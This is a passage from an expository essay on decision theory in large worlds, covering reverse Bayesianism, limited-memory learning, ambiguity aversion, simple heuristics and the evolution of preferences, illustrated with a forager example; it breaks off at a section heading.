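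Expected utility is useful in practice to anyone who works this way because it lets them replace a group of outcomes with their average. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that people who follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak denies that this makes them irrational but accepts that it is a disadvantage of her theory.

Even so, the appeal to an ideal does not justify a particular small-world calculation. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) points out that Savage's axioms support maximising expected utility when a person has explicitly modelled every uncertainty, but that this support does not automatically extend to small worlds. An engineer can measure friction and work out how much error she introduced by ignoring it. Jones cannot measure the error from the details he left out,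 even by checking whether his ranking stays the same when he adds a little more detail.

The usual proposal for dealing with states that nobody has thought of is to add one more state, "something else happens". Suppose a farmer must choose between maize and sorghum. Maize has an expected utility two units higher over the kinds of weather she knows about, and she gives "something else" a probability of 5%. Maize is still better unless sorghum would be better by more than 0.95 × 2 / 0.05 = 38 units in that state. If no harvest could make that much difference to her, she can plant maize without knowing what the surprise might be.

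The catch-all state is therefore useful when a person can limit how much is at stake in it. If the farmer might lose her land or her life to a surprise, she can't set such a limit, and the decision depends on a number she has no way to estimate. The catch-all also does little to help her learn. To apply Bayes' rule when something odd happens in the field, she needs to know how likely that observation would be if "something else" were true. And once she discovers a new blight, the rule doesn't determine how much of the 5% to assign to the blight and how much to keep for later surprises. Newton could have kept an open mind by admitting a 1% chance that his mechanics was wrong, but that would not have given him an alternative prediction.

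### When the evidence does not fix a probability

Shafer holds that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy with gambling, so people can judge it as they would any other argument. He argues that Savage's case for his postulates relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted, in reply to defenders of Savage who usually dismiss the evidence that people violate the postulates. He thinks people construct their probabilities and preferences as well as their small worlds. A smallholder who says that her well has a 45% chance of running dry is comparing her evidence to that of someone who draws a ticket from a drum in which 45 of the 100 tickets win.

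The analogy with games of chance is close for an insurer with fire records for ten thousand similar houses, and weak for the founder of a company whose product has no precedent. Shafer's approach allows for problems that differ from games of chance by different amounts and in different ways, and he adds that other arguments are sometimes more convincing. His approach gives no rule for deciding when the analogy is good enough, so people still have to rely on judgement, as Savage admitted they did with his own.

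The analogy can fail even when the list of states is short and complete. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". The words are invented, and someone who sees the poster can't tell whether they refer to enzymes, grammar or algebra. If she is asked for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, she might list two states, true and false, and give each a half. But she could equally well list four possibilities: cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites are a kind of cydophine, nothing is both, or neither class settles anything about the other. Equal shares would now give the first a quarter, so her answer depends on how she lists the possibilities.

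Gilboa and colleagues conclude that it would be irrational to pick a probability and insist on it. They argue that rationality requires having grounds for one's beliefs as well as keeping them consistent. A man who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy Savage's axioms and still be irrational. He gives harm a prior probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever the evidence. In their earlier *Rationality of Belief* (2007), they made the stronger claim that the axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality.

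Gilboa and colleagues apply the argument to a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and she doesn't know the probabilities. She could refuse to rank the two options and fall back on standard practice, but that gives up the axiom that a person can rank any two acts. Or she could rank them by their worst cases, but that violates the sure-thing principle. They admit that both approaches have drawbacks, since the first favours the status quo for no deeper reason and the second gives up an attractive principle. They think she may have no perfectly rational choice, only some that are more rational than others.

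She has to choose, but that doesn't mean she should invent a probability and then treat it as knowledge in every other decision. An orthodox critic would say that whatever she chooses implies a probability. Suppose the vaccine will certainly kill one baby and will save ten if the virus spreads. If she leaves it out and wants to minimise expected deaths, she must think the chance of spread is below 10%. But an outsider who infers this number from her choice has not found her reason for it. She may have followed standard practice without any opinion about the chance of spread, and she need not use a figure below 10% when she later decides how many hospital beds to prepare.

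Gilboa and colleagues also object to states that an analyst has to construct. Suppose someone can start a business in industry A or industry B, and either business would simply succeed or fail. Each state specifies both outcomes, so there are four states. She has two acts available, but Savage's theory requires her to rank every way of assigning success or failure to the four states, which makes 2^4 = 16 acts. One of these yields success exactly when only one of the two businesses would succeed. Nobody can offer her that act, and since she will start only one business, she will never find out which state was true. With ten industries there would be 1,024 states and 2^1,024 conceivable acts.

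An analyst can always make a list of states complete by having each state specify the answer to every relevant question. Gilboa and colleagues agree that this is no problem by itself. They object to also requiring her to have consistent preferences over all the acts that the list generates. Their objection is strongest when the evidence is poor, because she then has little basis for ranking the imaginary acts. If she has good records of how firms fare in each industry, the constructed states may be an awkward but harmless way to organise what she knows.

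### Size relative to memory

Binmore notes in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) that Savage never specified how complex or surprising a world must be before it stops being small, but is confident that Savage would have counted macroeconomics and finance as large. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, defines size by the ratio N/M. N is the number of possible states, which measures the world's complexity, and M is the number of positions in the learner's memory, which measures her ability. A world is small if N/M is small.

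In Leung's model, one of the N states is true and stays true. In each period the learner guesses the state, then receives a signal that is more likely in some states than in others. She never sees whether her guess was right. A learner who followed Bayes' rule with unlimited memory would eventually identify the state. Leung's learner is instead a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal positions. Her current position determines her guess, and the next signal determines, perhaps with some randomness, her next position. Before the first period she chooses these rules to maximize her long-run average utility.

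Suppose two states are equally likely, and each signal is twice as likely in the state it points to as in the other. An agent with two memory positions can do no better than guess the state the last signal pointed to, which is right 2/3 of the time. A third position lets her be confident of one state, confident of the other, or unsure. If she leaves a confident position only rarely, and only after a contrary signal, she can be right almost 4/5 of the time, because a complete change of mind now takes two steps instead of one.

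Now suppose there is a third state, as likely as each of the other two, and her memory stays the same size. Each signal is still twice as likely in its own state as in either of the others, so if she gives each state one memory position and follows the latest signal, she is right half the time. If she instead never guesses the third state and uses all three positions to tell the other two apart, she is right almost 4/5 of the time in those two states and never in the third, or about 53% of the time overall (2/3 × 4/5). She therefore does better on average by ignoring a state that she knows is possible. This advantage over following the latest signal disappears once each signal is three times as likely in its own state as in either of the others.

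Leung proves that in any given problem, the learner's loss relative to the Bayesian shrinks towards zero at least exponentially in M/N as her memory grows. The proof uses a star-shaped memory with one branch for each state. Signals that support a state move her outwards along its branch, and contrary signals sometimes move her back. Longer branches let her store more evidence before she changes her mind. The design works for any prior and utilities, provided it reflects how likely each signal is in each state.

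When the number of states and the agent's memory both grow without limit, the ratio between them matters most. Under some technical conditions, her errors vanish if the number of states grows more slowly than her memory. If it grows at least as fast, and no tiny fraction of the states carries a substantial share of the prior probability, she neglects almost every state and her proportion of correct guesses falls to zero, whatever rules she uses.

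The states worth ignoring are those that are improbable, matter little, or are hard for the agent to tell apart from others. Leung suggests that ignoring them could look like familiar biases. For example, a man who is fairly sure of his own ability may use his limited memory only to learn about his teammate, and so blame the teammate for every failure. Two people with the same prior and evidence can also disagree forever because their memories differ in size. The example that proves this is extreme, since one of them has only one memory position and can't learn anything.

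These results support part of Binmore's third step, since they show that a long list of known states can be too much for a limited mind and that the failure is gradual. But the ratio alone does not determine whether a world is small. Leung shows that for any number of states above two, and any memory with at least as many positions, there is some problem in which ignoring a state is best. More memory fixes this in a given problem, but how much the learner needs depends on the prior, the utilities and the quality of the signals. The model also limits her memory while she learns but not her ability to plan beforehand. It assumes that she chooses the best rules in advance by comparing average utilities across all N states, a calculation that Leung describes as generally intractable.

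Leung's model does not cover missing states. Every state that the learner ignores is on her list, and she ignores it because she knows how probable it is, what it is worth and what signals it would produce. Newton left out relativity because he had not thought of it. Extra memory would bring Leung's learner closer to the Bayesian, but it would not have given Newton the theory he lacked. The model also doesn't cover the forager's switching hillsides, because its true state never changes.

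## Deciding when the list of states is incomplete

A forager has picked berries in the same hills all her life, and she sorts years into wet ones and dry ones. She gives a wet year a probability of 0.6 and a dry year 0.4. Then a disease blackens the bushes, and her list of states needs another entry. She cannot use Bayes' rule to work out how probable the disease is, because the rule only rescales probabilities she already has, and she has none for the disease. She had never thought of it, so she had no opinion about whether it would happen, which is different from thinking it impossible. As Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, someone who gives an event zero probability would be willing to bet everything she owns against it.

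### Keeping the old odds

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) propose in *Reverse Bayesianism* that adding a new state should leave the ratio between the old states' probabilities unchanged. If the forager gives the disease a probability of 0.1, she splits the remaining 0.9 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so a wet year falls to 0.54 and a dry year to 0.36. The name fits because Bayes' rule reverses this change. If she later learns that this year is free of disease, she divides 0.54 by 0.9, and the probability of a wet year returns to 0.6.

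Karni and Vierø assume that she maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and add two conditions to link the two stages. First, the discovery must not change how she ranks lotteries over consequences she already knew about. Second, if two plans turn out equally well in every diseased year, she must rank them as she did before she heard of the disease.

These conditions fix the ratio. Suppose one plan would bring her 2 extra units of utility in a wet year, another would bring 3 extra units in a dry year, and the plans are otherwise identical. Before she learned of the disease, she was indifferent between them because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. The disease affects both plans equally, so she must still be indifferent. Her new probability of a wet year times 2 must therefore equal her new probability of a dry year times 3, which keeps the two probabilities in a ratio of 3 to 2. The second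 condition extends Savage's sure-thing principle to states that the person has only just discovered.

The rule does not say how probable the disease is, and her choice may depend on this. Suppose she can spend the season in a valley or on a ridge, with these invented utilities:

| Place | Wet year | Dry year | Diseased year | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
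| Valley | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6.8 | 6.12 |
| Ridge | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.26 |

She used to prefer the valley, but she prefers the ridge once she gives the disease a probability of 0.1. If she had given it 0.05, she would have stayed in the valley. The two are equally good at a probability of about 0.074, and the theory doesn't determine whether hers should be above or below that.

Karni and Vierø accept that their model does not predict this number but deny that this is a special weakness. Bayesian theory does not specify what a person's prior should be either. Savage inferred it from her choices, and an observer could infer the probability of the disease from her choices after the discovery. This reply is fair if the aim is to describe a consistent person, but it doesn't help a forager who is trying to decide what to do.

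### What the old states covered

In this model, as with the two industries, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. A forager with two places to pick, each yielding a full basket or an empty one, therefore faces four possible states. If she discovers a third possible result, a basket of rotten berries, there are nine states, five of them new. If she instead discovers a third place to pick, there are eight, because each of the original four splits in two. When a discovery only splits the old states, they still cover every possibility, so keeping the ratios between their probabilities also keeps each old state's total probability the same.

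The disease could enter her list in either way, and her new probabilities depend on which. Suppose it strikes only in wet years and ruins one wet year in six. If "wet" always meant any year with heavy rain, the discovery splits the wet state. Her 0.6 becomes 0.5 for a healthy wet year and 0.1 for a diseased one, and a dry year stays at 0.4. If "wet" meant a normal wet year with good bushes, the disease is an additional state, and the rule gives 0.54 for a normal wet year, 0.36 for a dry year and 0.1 for a diseased one. She follows the same rule in both cases, but a dry year is more probable in the first. Her past use of the word doesn't show which she meant, because she had never seen a diseased year.

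The two readings agree if the disease is equally likely in wet and dry years. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles, to which someone unexpectedly adds some red ones. However many red marbles are added, black and white remain equally likely because all the original marbles are still in the urn. The forager has no such guarantee about wet and dry years, since whatever brought the disease may also have changed the weather.

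A discovery can also remove old states, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to cover this. For example, the forager might once have included states in which bad air rots the fruit, and she may drop them when she learns that a fungus causes the rot.

Schipper asks why a person should keep her old ratios when her old list has just proved defective. He shows that even slight doubt about them can make the rule fail. In his argument, adapted here to the forager, she is 90% confident that wet and dry years have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 10% confident that they are equally likely. She acts on whichever view she holds with most confidence, so she uses 0.6 and 0.4. When she learns of the disease, she divides her 90% equally among ten versions of the first view, which give the disease probabilities of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, so each version gets 9%. She can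 think of only one version of the second view, and it keeps its 10%. She now has most confidence in that version, so she starts treating wet and dry years as equally likely, although she has learnt nothing about the weather.

The reversal depends on her acting on one view and ignoring the rest. If she averaged all the views, and both camps gave the disease the same probability on average, her odds of a wet year against a dry one would stay at 59 to 41. But Schipper's example shows that an observer could see the ratio change in someone who follows the rule within each of her views. He treats this as both a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and a possible generalisation of it, and thinks it may suit discoveries that transform a person's outlook.

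The source of the news can matter too. If the forager hears about the disease from a trader who has roots to sell, she should ask why he told her. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that when one negotiator adds possibilities to another's list for strategic reasons, keeping the old ratios could conflict with what the first negotiator had an incentive to reveal. In its model, the newly informed negotiator therefore keeps the ratios only among the kinds of opponent she cannot rule out.

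### How people react to surprises

Becker and colleagues tested the rule in two experiments. In the first, participants watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, without knowing these proportions, and estimated the chance of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a second urn with a new prize and added its contents to the first. Participants gave new estimates, and the ratio between the estimated chances of the two original prizes showed no systematic change. In the second experiment, participants drew marbles from an urn without knowing what colours it held. Their estimates again fitted the rule, even though they made well-known errors in ordinary Bayesian updating.

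These results support reverse Bayesianism in the case where it is easiest to defend, because the original balls stayed in the urn. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this research, reports that when a change of regime might have replaced the old world altogether, participants eventually abandoned their earlier view for a completely different one. The forager's disease could be an addition to the old world or a sign that it has been replaced, and people seem to respond differently to the two.

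In the first experiment, participants on average gave no probability to prizes they had not seen, even when the experimenters had warned them that new prizes might appear. Those who had been warned began to allow for more new prizes only after a new prize had appeared. In the second experiment, about a third of the participants still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws.

Someone who expects surprises can reserve some probability for them in a catch-all state. In an example from Schipper, a woman sampling balls from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with 1/4 and some new colour with 1/4. After drawing a green ball, she gives green 1/16 and further new colours 3/16. Green's probability comes entirely from the "new colour" state, so red and blue keep their probabilities as well as their ratio. Karni and Vierø (2016) also let a person assign a utility to consequences that she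 cannot describe and that may not exist.

A person who expects surprises may also look for them. In most models of learning, she tries unfamiliar options only to find out which of her existing theories is right, and never suspects that all of them are wrong, however often events have surprised her. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) presents a model in which she also values discovering something she could not have foreseen, but the unknown attracts her only when she expects little from the options she knows about. A forager with these values would try a strange root only in a year when the berries looked poor.

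### Revising utilities as well

The disease may change what the forager notices about her consequences as well as her states. She may once have thought of a year's food as either enough or not enough, and now distinguish hunger from starvation. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends Savage's theory to changes in a person's awareness of both states and consequences. A person's list of either may leave something out or be too coarse. An island's planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station may not have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without considering which direction it would come from. Dietrich compares the person's current list to Savage's small world and the full description to the grand world, but he allows the small world to change.

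He replaces Savage's postulates with six axioms that apply across changes in awareness. From these he proves that the person maximises expected utility at every stage and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules. First, she may multiply the utilities of unaffected consequences by a positive number and add a constant. Second, the probabilities of unaffected events keep the same ratios to one another, as in reverse Bayesianism. Third, there are enough events with fixed probabilities, such as coin tosses, to measure the others against. If her awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's. The lists may be finite at every stage, as long as she could refine them, for example by taking some coin tosses into account.

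The first rule may seem to make no difference, since multiplying and shifting utilities does not alter any choice. But there may be no single scale that works at every stage. In one of Dietrich's examples, a person's utilities are simply ranks among the consequences she currently distinguishes. Suppose the forager works this way and never distinguishes more than three conditions at once:

| Conditions she distinguishes | Utilities, in the same order |
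|---|---|
| Starving, hungry, fed | 1, 2, 3 |
| Hungry, fed, feasting | 1, 2, 3 |
| Starving, fed, feasting | 1, 2, 3 |

In the first two rows, the steps from starving to hungry, from hungry to fed and from fed to feasting are all equal. On a common scale, going from starving to fed would therefore be worth twice as much as going from fed to feasting. In the third row, these two improvements are worth the same, so no common scale fits all three rows. She still obeys Dietrich's first rule, because any two rows share only two conditions, and she ranks those two in the same order each time.

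Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery leaves a person's ranking of lotteries over known consequences unchanged, so her old utilities carry over and any new consequence gets a utility on the same scale. Dietrich's theory is more general, but it permits some odd behaviour. A person might find it unlikely that either of two countries will attack the other, yet think war between them likely when she does not consider who would start it. Dietrich's second rule allows this because it compares probabilities only when the person describes an event in the same way. He sets out a stronger rule that would forbid it, but his axioms do not imply that rule.

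### Upper and lower probabilities

Both theories require the forager to settle on one probability for the disease. Binmore thinks she has no basis for one just after the surprise, when she has only her beliefs about the old events. His minimal extension of Bayesian theory keeps the probabilities of the old events and gives each new event a range of probabilities. The range runs from the probability of the largest old event inside the new one to the probability of the smallest old event that contains it.

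Binmore illustrates this with an urn based on Daniel Ellsberg's work. It holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. The events with known probabilities are drawing red, at 1/3, and not drawing red, at 2/3. Drawing white contains no event with a known positive probability, so its lower probability is 0. The smallest event with a known probability that contains it is "not red", so its upper probability is 2/3. These are the probabilities of drawing white if none or all of the 20 balls are white.

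Binmore values a bet by taking a weighted average of the two bounds. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.6 on the lower bound and 0.4 on the upper one. Each of the bets below pays the same prize.

| Bet wins on | Lower probability | Upper probability | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| White | 0 | 2/3 | 0.267 |
| Red or black | 1/3 | 1 | 0.600 |
| White or black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

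She would rather bet on red than on white, but she would also rather bet on "white or black" than on "red or black". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because if red is more probable than white, "red or black" must be more probable than "white or black". She therefore violates the sure-thing principle, and economists call her preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. If she weighted the two bounds equally, she would be indifferent within each pair, as if she thought black and white equally likely.

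Binmore also considers a weighted geometric mean, which raises each bound to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. He finds it more attractive because ambiguity aversion is built in and Bayes' rule still works for updating the bounds. But if one bound is zero and has some weight, the mean is zero. Using the mean directly as the chance of winning then makes a bet on white worthless, even though up to two thirds of the balls may be white.

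The forager faces the same difficulty. Wet and dry years keep their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the probability of a disease that could strike in either has a range from 0 to 1. If the disease strikes only in wet years, the range is 0 to 0.6. Using a geometric mean for the first disease, she would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if it appears. Using an arithmetic mean with a weight of 0.9 on the lower bound, she would value the ticket as if the disease had a probability of 0.1. She would put the same value on a ticket that pays out if the disease does not appear, although one of the two tickets is bound to win. With Binmore's method she doesn't have to invent a probability, but when the range runs from 0 to 1, the value she puts on a ticket depends entirely on the weight she chooses.

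### Evidence from Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg predicted in 1961 that people betting on such an urn would not choose as Bayesian theory recommends. Binmore acknowledges that many experiments have confirmed this, and that most economists now regard ambiguity aversion as a settled fact about most people. Participants typically prefer to bet on red rather than black.

Binmore nevertheless cites a 2012 paper on an experiment he ran with Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve, which found very little ambiguity aversion. Charness, Karni and Levin reported similar results in 2013, as did Stahl in 2014. Binmore thinks the crucial factor is whether participants suspect the experimenter of interfering with the draw. He cites a 2009 study by Briony Pulford, in which merely asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made them more averse to ambiguity. A suspicious participant's list of states must include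 ways the experimenter might cheat, so she faces a larger world than the one described in the instructions.

This explanation could reconcile the two sets of results, but Binmore has a stake in the dispute, and suspicion may not explain every earlier finding. He does not claim that the exceptions vindicate expected utility, and he notes that the theory seems to do reasonably well only when experimenters also exclude some participants, such as those who cannot simplify a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries, or who change their answers when the wording changes.

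The urn is also an imperfect test of his proposal for surprises. Participants know from the start that a ball must be red, black or white, and the only thing they don't know is the proportions. Someone could dislike unknown proportions but not mind a new colour, and this may have been true of the participants in the study by Becker and colleagues. Warning them that new prizes might appear raised the amount they wanted for giving up a gamble, which the experimenters interpreted as hope rather than fear.

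### Simple rules

The forager could also stop estimating probabilities and follow a simple rule, such as going wherever she last found healthy bushes. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, argue that searching for an optimal response can be counterproductive in large worlds. A manufacturer who wants to use as little metal as possible in a soup tin can find the best shape by geometry, but an aircraft manufacturer can't prove that a flight control system is optimal, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. Brighton and Gigerenzer treat foraging as a problem of the second kind, in which an animal has to infer where food will be from where it has found food before.

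Statistics gives one reason why a rule that ignores information can do better than one that uses it. An estimate can be wrong because of bias, when the method errs in one direction on average, or because of variance, when the result depends too much on which small sample was drawn. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so a method can reduce its error by accepting some bias in exchange for much less variance.

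Suppose the hillsides where the forager picks differ in their long-run yields, with a standard deviation of 1 basket, and the weather shifts each year's yield with a standard deviation of 3 baskets. She wants to estimate the long-run yield of one hillside. If she averages its yields over the last four years, her estimate is unbiased, but its mean squared error is 3²/4 = 2.25. If she ignores its record and uses the average for all the hillsides, which we can suppose she knows well, the mean squared error is only 1. She needs more than nine years of the hillside's record before averaging it gives the smaller error.

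A Bayesian can reply that she should use both the hillside's own record and the general average. If she knows the two standard deviations, the best estimate gives the record a weight of 4/13 and the average a weight of 9/13. Its mean squared error is 9/13, or about 0.69, which is lower than that of either simpler method. On this view, ignoring the record works only because the result is close to the estimate she would get from a good prior, and a better Bayesian calculation will always do at least as well.

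That is true if the prior is right. Suppose she wrongly believes that the hillsides differ with a standard deviation of 3 baskets. Her calculation then gives the hillside's own record a weight of 0.8, and her squared error is 0.8² × 2.25 + 0.2² × 1 = 1.48. Her estimate would be the best one if her belief were true, but as it is, she does worse than someone who ignored the record, whose squared error is 1. The simple rule can also fail. If the hillsides differed with a standard deviation of 2 baskets, its squared error would be 4, compared with 2.25 from using the hillside's own record alone. A simple rule can be used without stating any assumptions about the world, but it still works only under certain conditions.

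### What each proposal takes as given

After the disease, the forager may not know which of her old assumptions still hold. The proposals ask her to rely on different ones.

| Proposal | What she must be able to trust | What she must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Bayesianism | Her old ratios, and her view of what the old states covered | The probability of the disease |
| Dietrich's rules | The same, plus some events with fixed probabilities | The probability of the disease and the utility of any new consequence |
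| Binmore's extension | The probabilities of her old events | How much weight to give each bound |
| A simple rule | That the rule suits the hills as they now are | Which rule to follow |

If the disease is the only change in the hills, she has good reason to keep her old odds on the weather, and the first three proposals all let her. Those proposals are less useful if the climate has changed too, because her old odds may then also be wrong. A simple rule does not need those odds, but she has seen too few diseased years to learn which rule works. She might have to rely on one she did not choose, such as an inherited distaste for rotten fruit.

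## Why offspring are too few to learn from

Instead of a distaste for rotten fruit, the forager might have inherited a reflex to spit out anything soft and sour. Or she might have inherited a wish for healthy children, and enough intelligence to work out that rotten fruit puts them at risk. Either could protect her, but they would fail in different ways, so explaining why she inherited the distaste takes two arguments.

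### When a fixed response is enough

Sea slugs will eat almost anything, including their own eggs. But a slug that is laying releases a hormone that suppresses eating, so it leaves the eggs alone. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, uses this example to show that an animal can behave appropriately without ranking anything. Laying switches off eating without the slug rating its eggs as poor food, much as a sensor in a car sets off the air bag without any input from the steering or the brakes.

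Spurrett uses "preference" for an internal state, not necessarily conscious, that represents how much an action or outcome is worth to the animal. He argues that preferences are useful when an animal can use the same limbs in several ways and the benefits and drawbacks of those uses keep changing. A bird can fly to a pond, look for seeds or hide from a hawk, but it can't do all three at once. How much it should risk for a drink depends on how thirsty and hungry it is and how close the hawk is. A single scale of value lets it compare thirst, hunger and danger. Calories would not work as the scale, because an animal is sometimes shorter of water or time than of energy.

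The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in a 2003 book that drives such as hunger and thirst, arranged in a fairly fixed order of priority, are usually enough for most animals. An animal can generally trust its thirst because its own body, unlike the outside world, contains no rivals or predators that gain by deceiving it.

Spurrett replies that an animal's needs are harder to detect than this suggests. Human skin has about eight cold receptors for every warm one on the nose and almost no cold receptors on the lips, so the brain has to combine many signals before a person can tell whether she needs to warm up. A strictly fixed order of priority also wastes opportunities. If thirst always takes priority over hunger, an animal will give up any amount of food for one more sip. Rats were more flexible in a 1996 experiment by Shizgal and Conover, where they had to choose between a sugar solution and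 rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain and traded one off against the other.

Spurrett accepts that part of the disagreement is about words, since a drive that grows stronger with need is already close to what he calls a preference. He also accepts that preferences take energy to build and run, so he expects animals to have them only where the gains outweigh the energy used. An animal might rank its foods in detail but switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes some threshold. So the case against reflexes depends on the animal and the choice, and it is strong for a forager with many foods to look for and many places to look.

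### Delegating the search for food

Economists call the party that sets a job the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. When the owner of a firm hires a manager, for example, the manager knows far more about the daily business than the owner does. The owner sees only the profits, so he designs a contract that rewards the manager for using that knowledge well. In 1994 Binmore proposed treating natural selection as the principal and the individual as the agent.

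The metaphor stands for a long, unplanned process in which people whose inherited wants led them to leave more offspring became more common. Rayo and Robson point out that an owner has to take the manager's wants as given and pay him accordingly, whereas in the evolutionary version the principal chooses the agent's wants. But the principal cannot tell the agent anything, so the experience of her ancestors has to reach her as a want, such as the liking for fat.

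Robson and Robalino illustrate the division of labour with a model of foraging. An individual chooses among several foods i and locations j. Each attempt to find food i at location j succeeds with probability p(i, j). Attempts are so frequent that luck averages out, so each location supplies its food at a steady rate. She also chooses what share of her time to spend on each food. Her rate of producing offspring is a function λ (lambda) of the resulting flows of food, and it rises with the amount of each food.

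If the success rates had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have given people an inherited routine that sent them to the best location for each food and divided their time correctly. Robson and Robalino think this is implausible, because local conditions change too quickly. In their model, an individual who knows the success rates does best if she inherits λ as her utility function and works out the rest for herself.

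To see what she gains, suppose there are two foods, berries and fish, and λ is the sum of the square roots of their flows, so a mix is better than the same total of one food. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | North hill (berries) | South hill (berries) | River (fish) | Lake (fish) | Best use of her time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 75% on the north hill, 25% at the river |
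| Second year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 25% on the south hill, 75% at the lake |

In the first year her best plan gives her √(0.75 × 0.6) + √(0.25 × 0.2) = 0.89, and the best plan for the second year gives her the same. If she inherited the first year's routine and followed it in the second, she would get only √(0.75 × 0.1) + √(0.25 × 0.3) = 0.55, or almost 40% fewer offspring. Her taste for a mixed diet is the same in both years, so in Savage's terms U stays fixed and only P changes.

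A creature needs both beliefs and desires to act. If it knew where to find fish but wanted nothing, it would have no reason to go there. Spurrett says in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that philosophers have nonetheless put more effort into explaining how belief evolved than how desire did.

An animal could instead inherit a separate routine for every pattern of success rates. If each of the four locations could be good, fair or poor, there would be 81 patterns, and with ten locations, 59,049. Rayo and Robson think an animal that draws its own inferences is likely to be more efficient than one that inherits all these routines, though they call this speculative.

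Delegation is harder than the model suggests, because the individual in the model already knows the success rates. A real forager has to learn them, and if her beliefs are faulty, that may be a second reason for selection to shift her wants away from λ.

### Storing choices or storing utilities

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives another reason to have utilities, which is that they may take less room in the brain. Suppose an animal meets N goods, two at a time. It could store the right choice for every pair, which makes N(N − 1)/2 choices. Or it could store one utility for each good and pick whichever good has the higher number. If each stored choice costs d, each stored utility costs c, and the machinery for comparing utilities costs C, then the totals are

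d × N(N − 1)/2 for stored choices, and C + c × N for stored utilities.

With 10 goods, the animal must store either 45 choices or 10 utilities, and with 100 goods, either 4,950 choices or 100 utilities. If each stored item uses one unit of energy and the machinery for comparing utilities uses 100, utilities take less energy once there are 16 goods or more. This saving is possible because the goods have a consistent order by fitness. If berries are better than roots and roots are better than grass, then berries are better than grass, and an animal with utilities doesn't have to store that separately.

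Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, sees no reason why an animal without utilities should have to store its choices in pairs. He also thinks Robson counts the resources needed to encode utilities in the genes and grow a brain that can use them, but leaves out the resources needed to use that brain every time the animal compares two goods.

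An animal could store a single ranked list instead of thousands of pairs, but that list would already be a utility function in the thin sense that economists use, since numbering the items from the bottom would give each good a utility. Vromen's point is more damaging, because Robson's count shows only that a consistent ranking saves storage, and a reflex might still take fewer resources to use.

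The count also doesn't explain how utilities help with novelty, which is Robson's main reason for thinking they evolved. As Vromen notes, selection can attach a utility to a new good only if the good stays around for a long time. This is less of a problem if people inherit likings for properties that many foods share, such as sweetness. They will then value a new sweet fruit the first time they try it.

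### One trial of each

So far the argument explains why the forager has wants, but not why she wants food. She could have wanted only offspring and been left to work out what to eat as well, by trying different diets and sticking with the one that produced the most children.

Robson and Robalino answer that an individual would have too few children to learn from. In a population of constant size, a couple leaves two offspring on average. Robson and Robalino illustrate the problem with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An individual who doesn't know the probabilities tries each option once, commits to whichever gave her more offspring, and tosses a coin if they gave the same number.

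She gets two from A and one from B with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and then chooses A. The two options tie with probability 4/9, and she then tosses a coin, which leads her to choose A half the time. So she chooses A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and makes the wrong choice a third of the time.

More trials would help, but she can't have them. The first row of this table shows Robson and Robalino's case, and the other two rows apply the same rule to more trials.

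| Trials of each option | Average number of offspring born during the trials | Chance of committing to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 30 | 6.5% |
| 50 | 150 | 0.03% |

Selection would act against these mistakes. Someone with an inborn preference for A has 5/3 offspring on average. If we ignore the offspring from the trials, an experimenter has 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9. This is only 7% fewer, but the difference compounds. If the two types start out equally common, after twenty generations there will be about a quarter as many experimenters as people born preferring A. Counting the trials makes the gap wider, because an experimenter spends half of them on B.

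Robson and Robalino compare an inherited preference with one person's experience, but a forager can also watch her neighbours. Fifty families on each diet would give her as much evidence as fifty trials of each option. But she would have to know what each family had eaten and allow for everything else that affected how many children they had. Vromen notes that culture plays almost no part in Robson's account. Culture could make learning from births less hopeless, at least in a large, stable group with a good memory.

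The example is also limited because it contains no intermediate good. The lucky type inherits a preference for option A itself and never learns anything. To show that food is worth learning from, we need a model in which people eat.

### Robson's bandit

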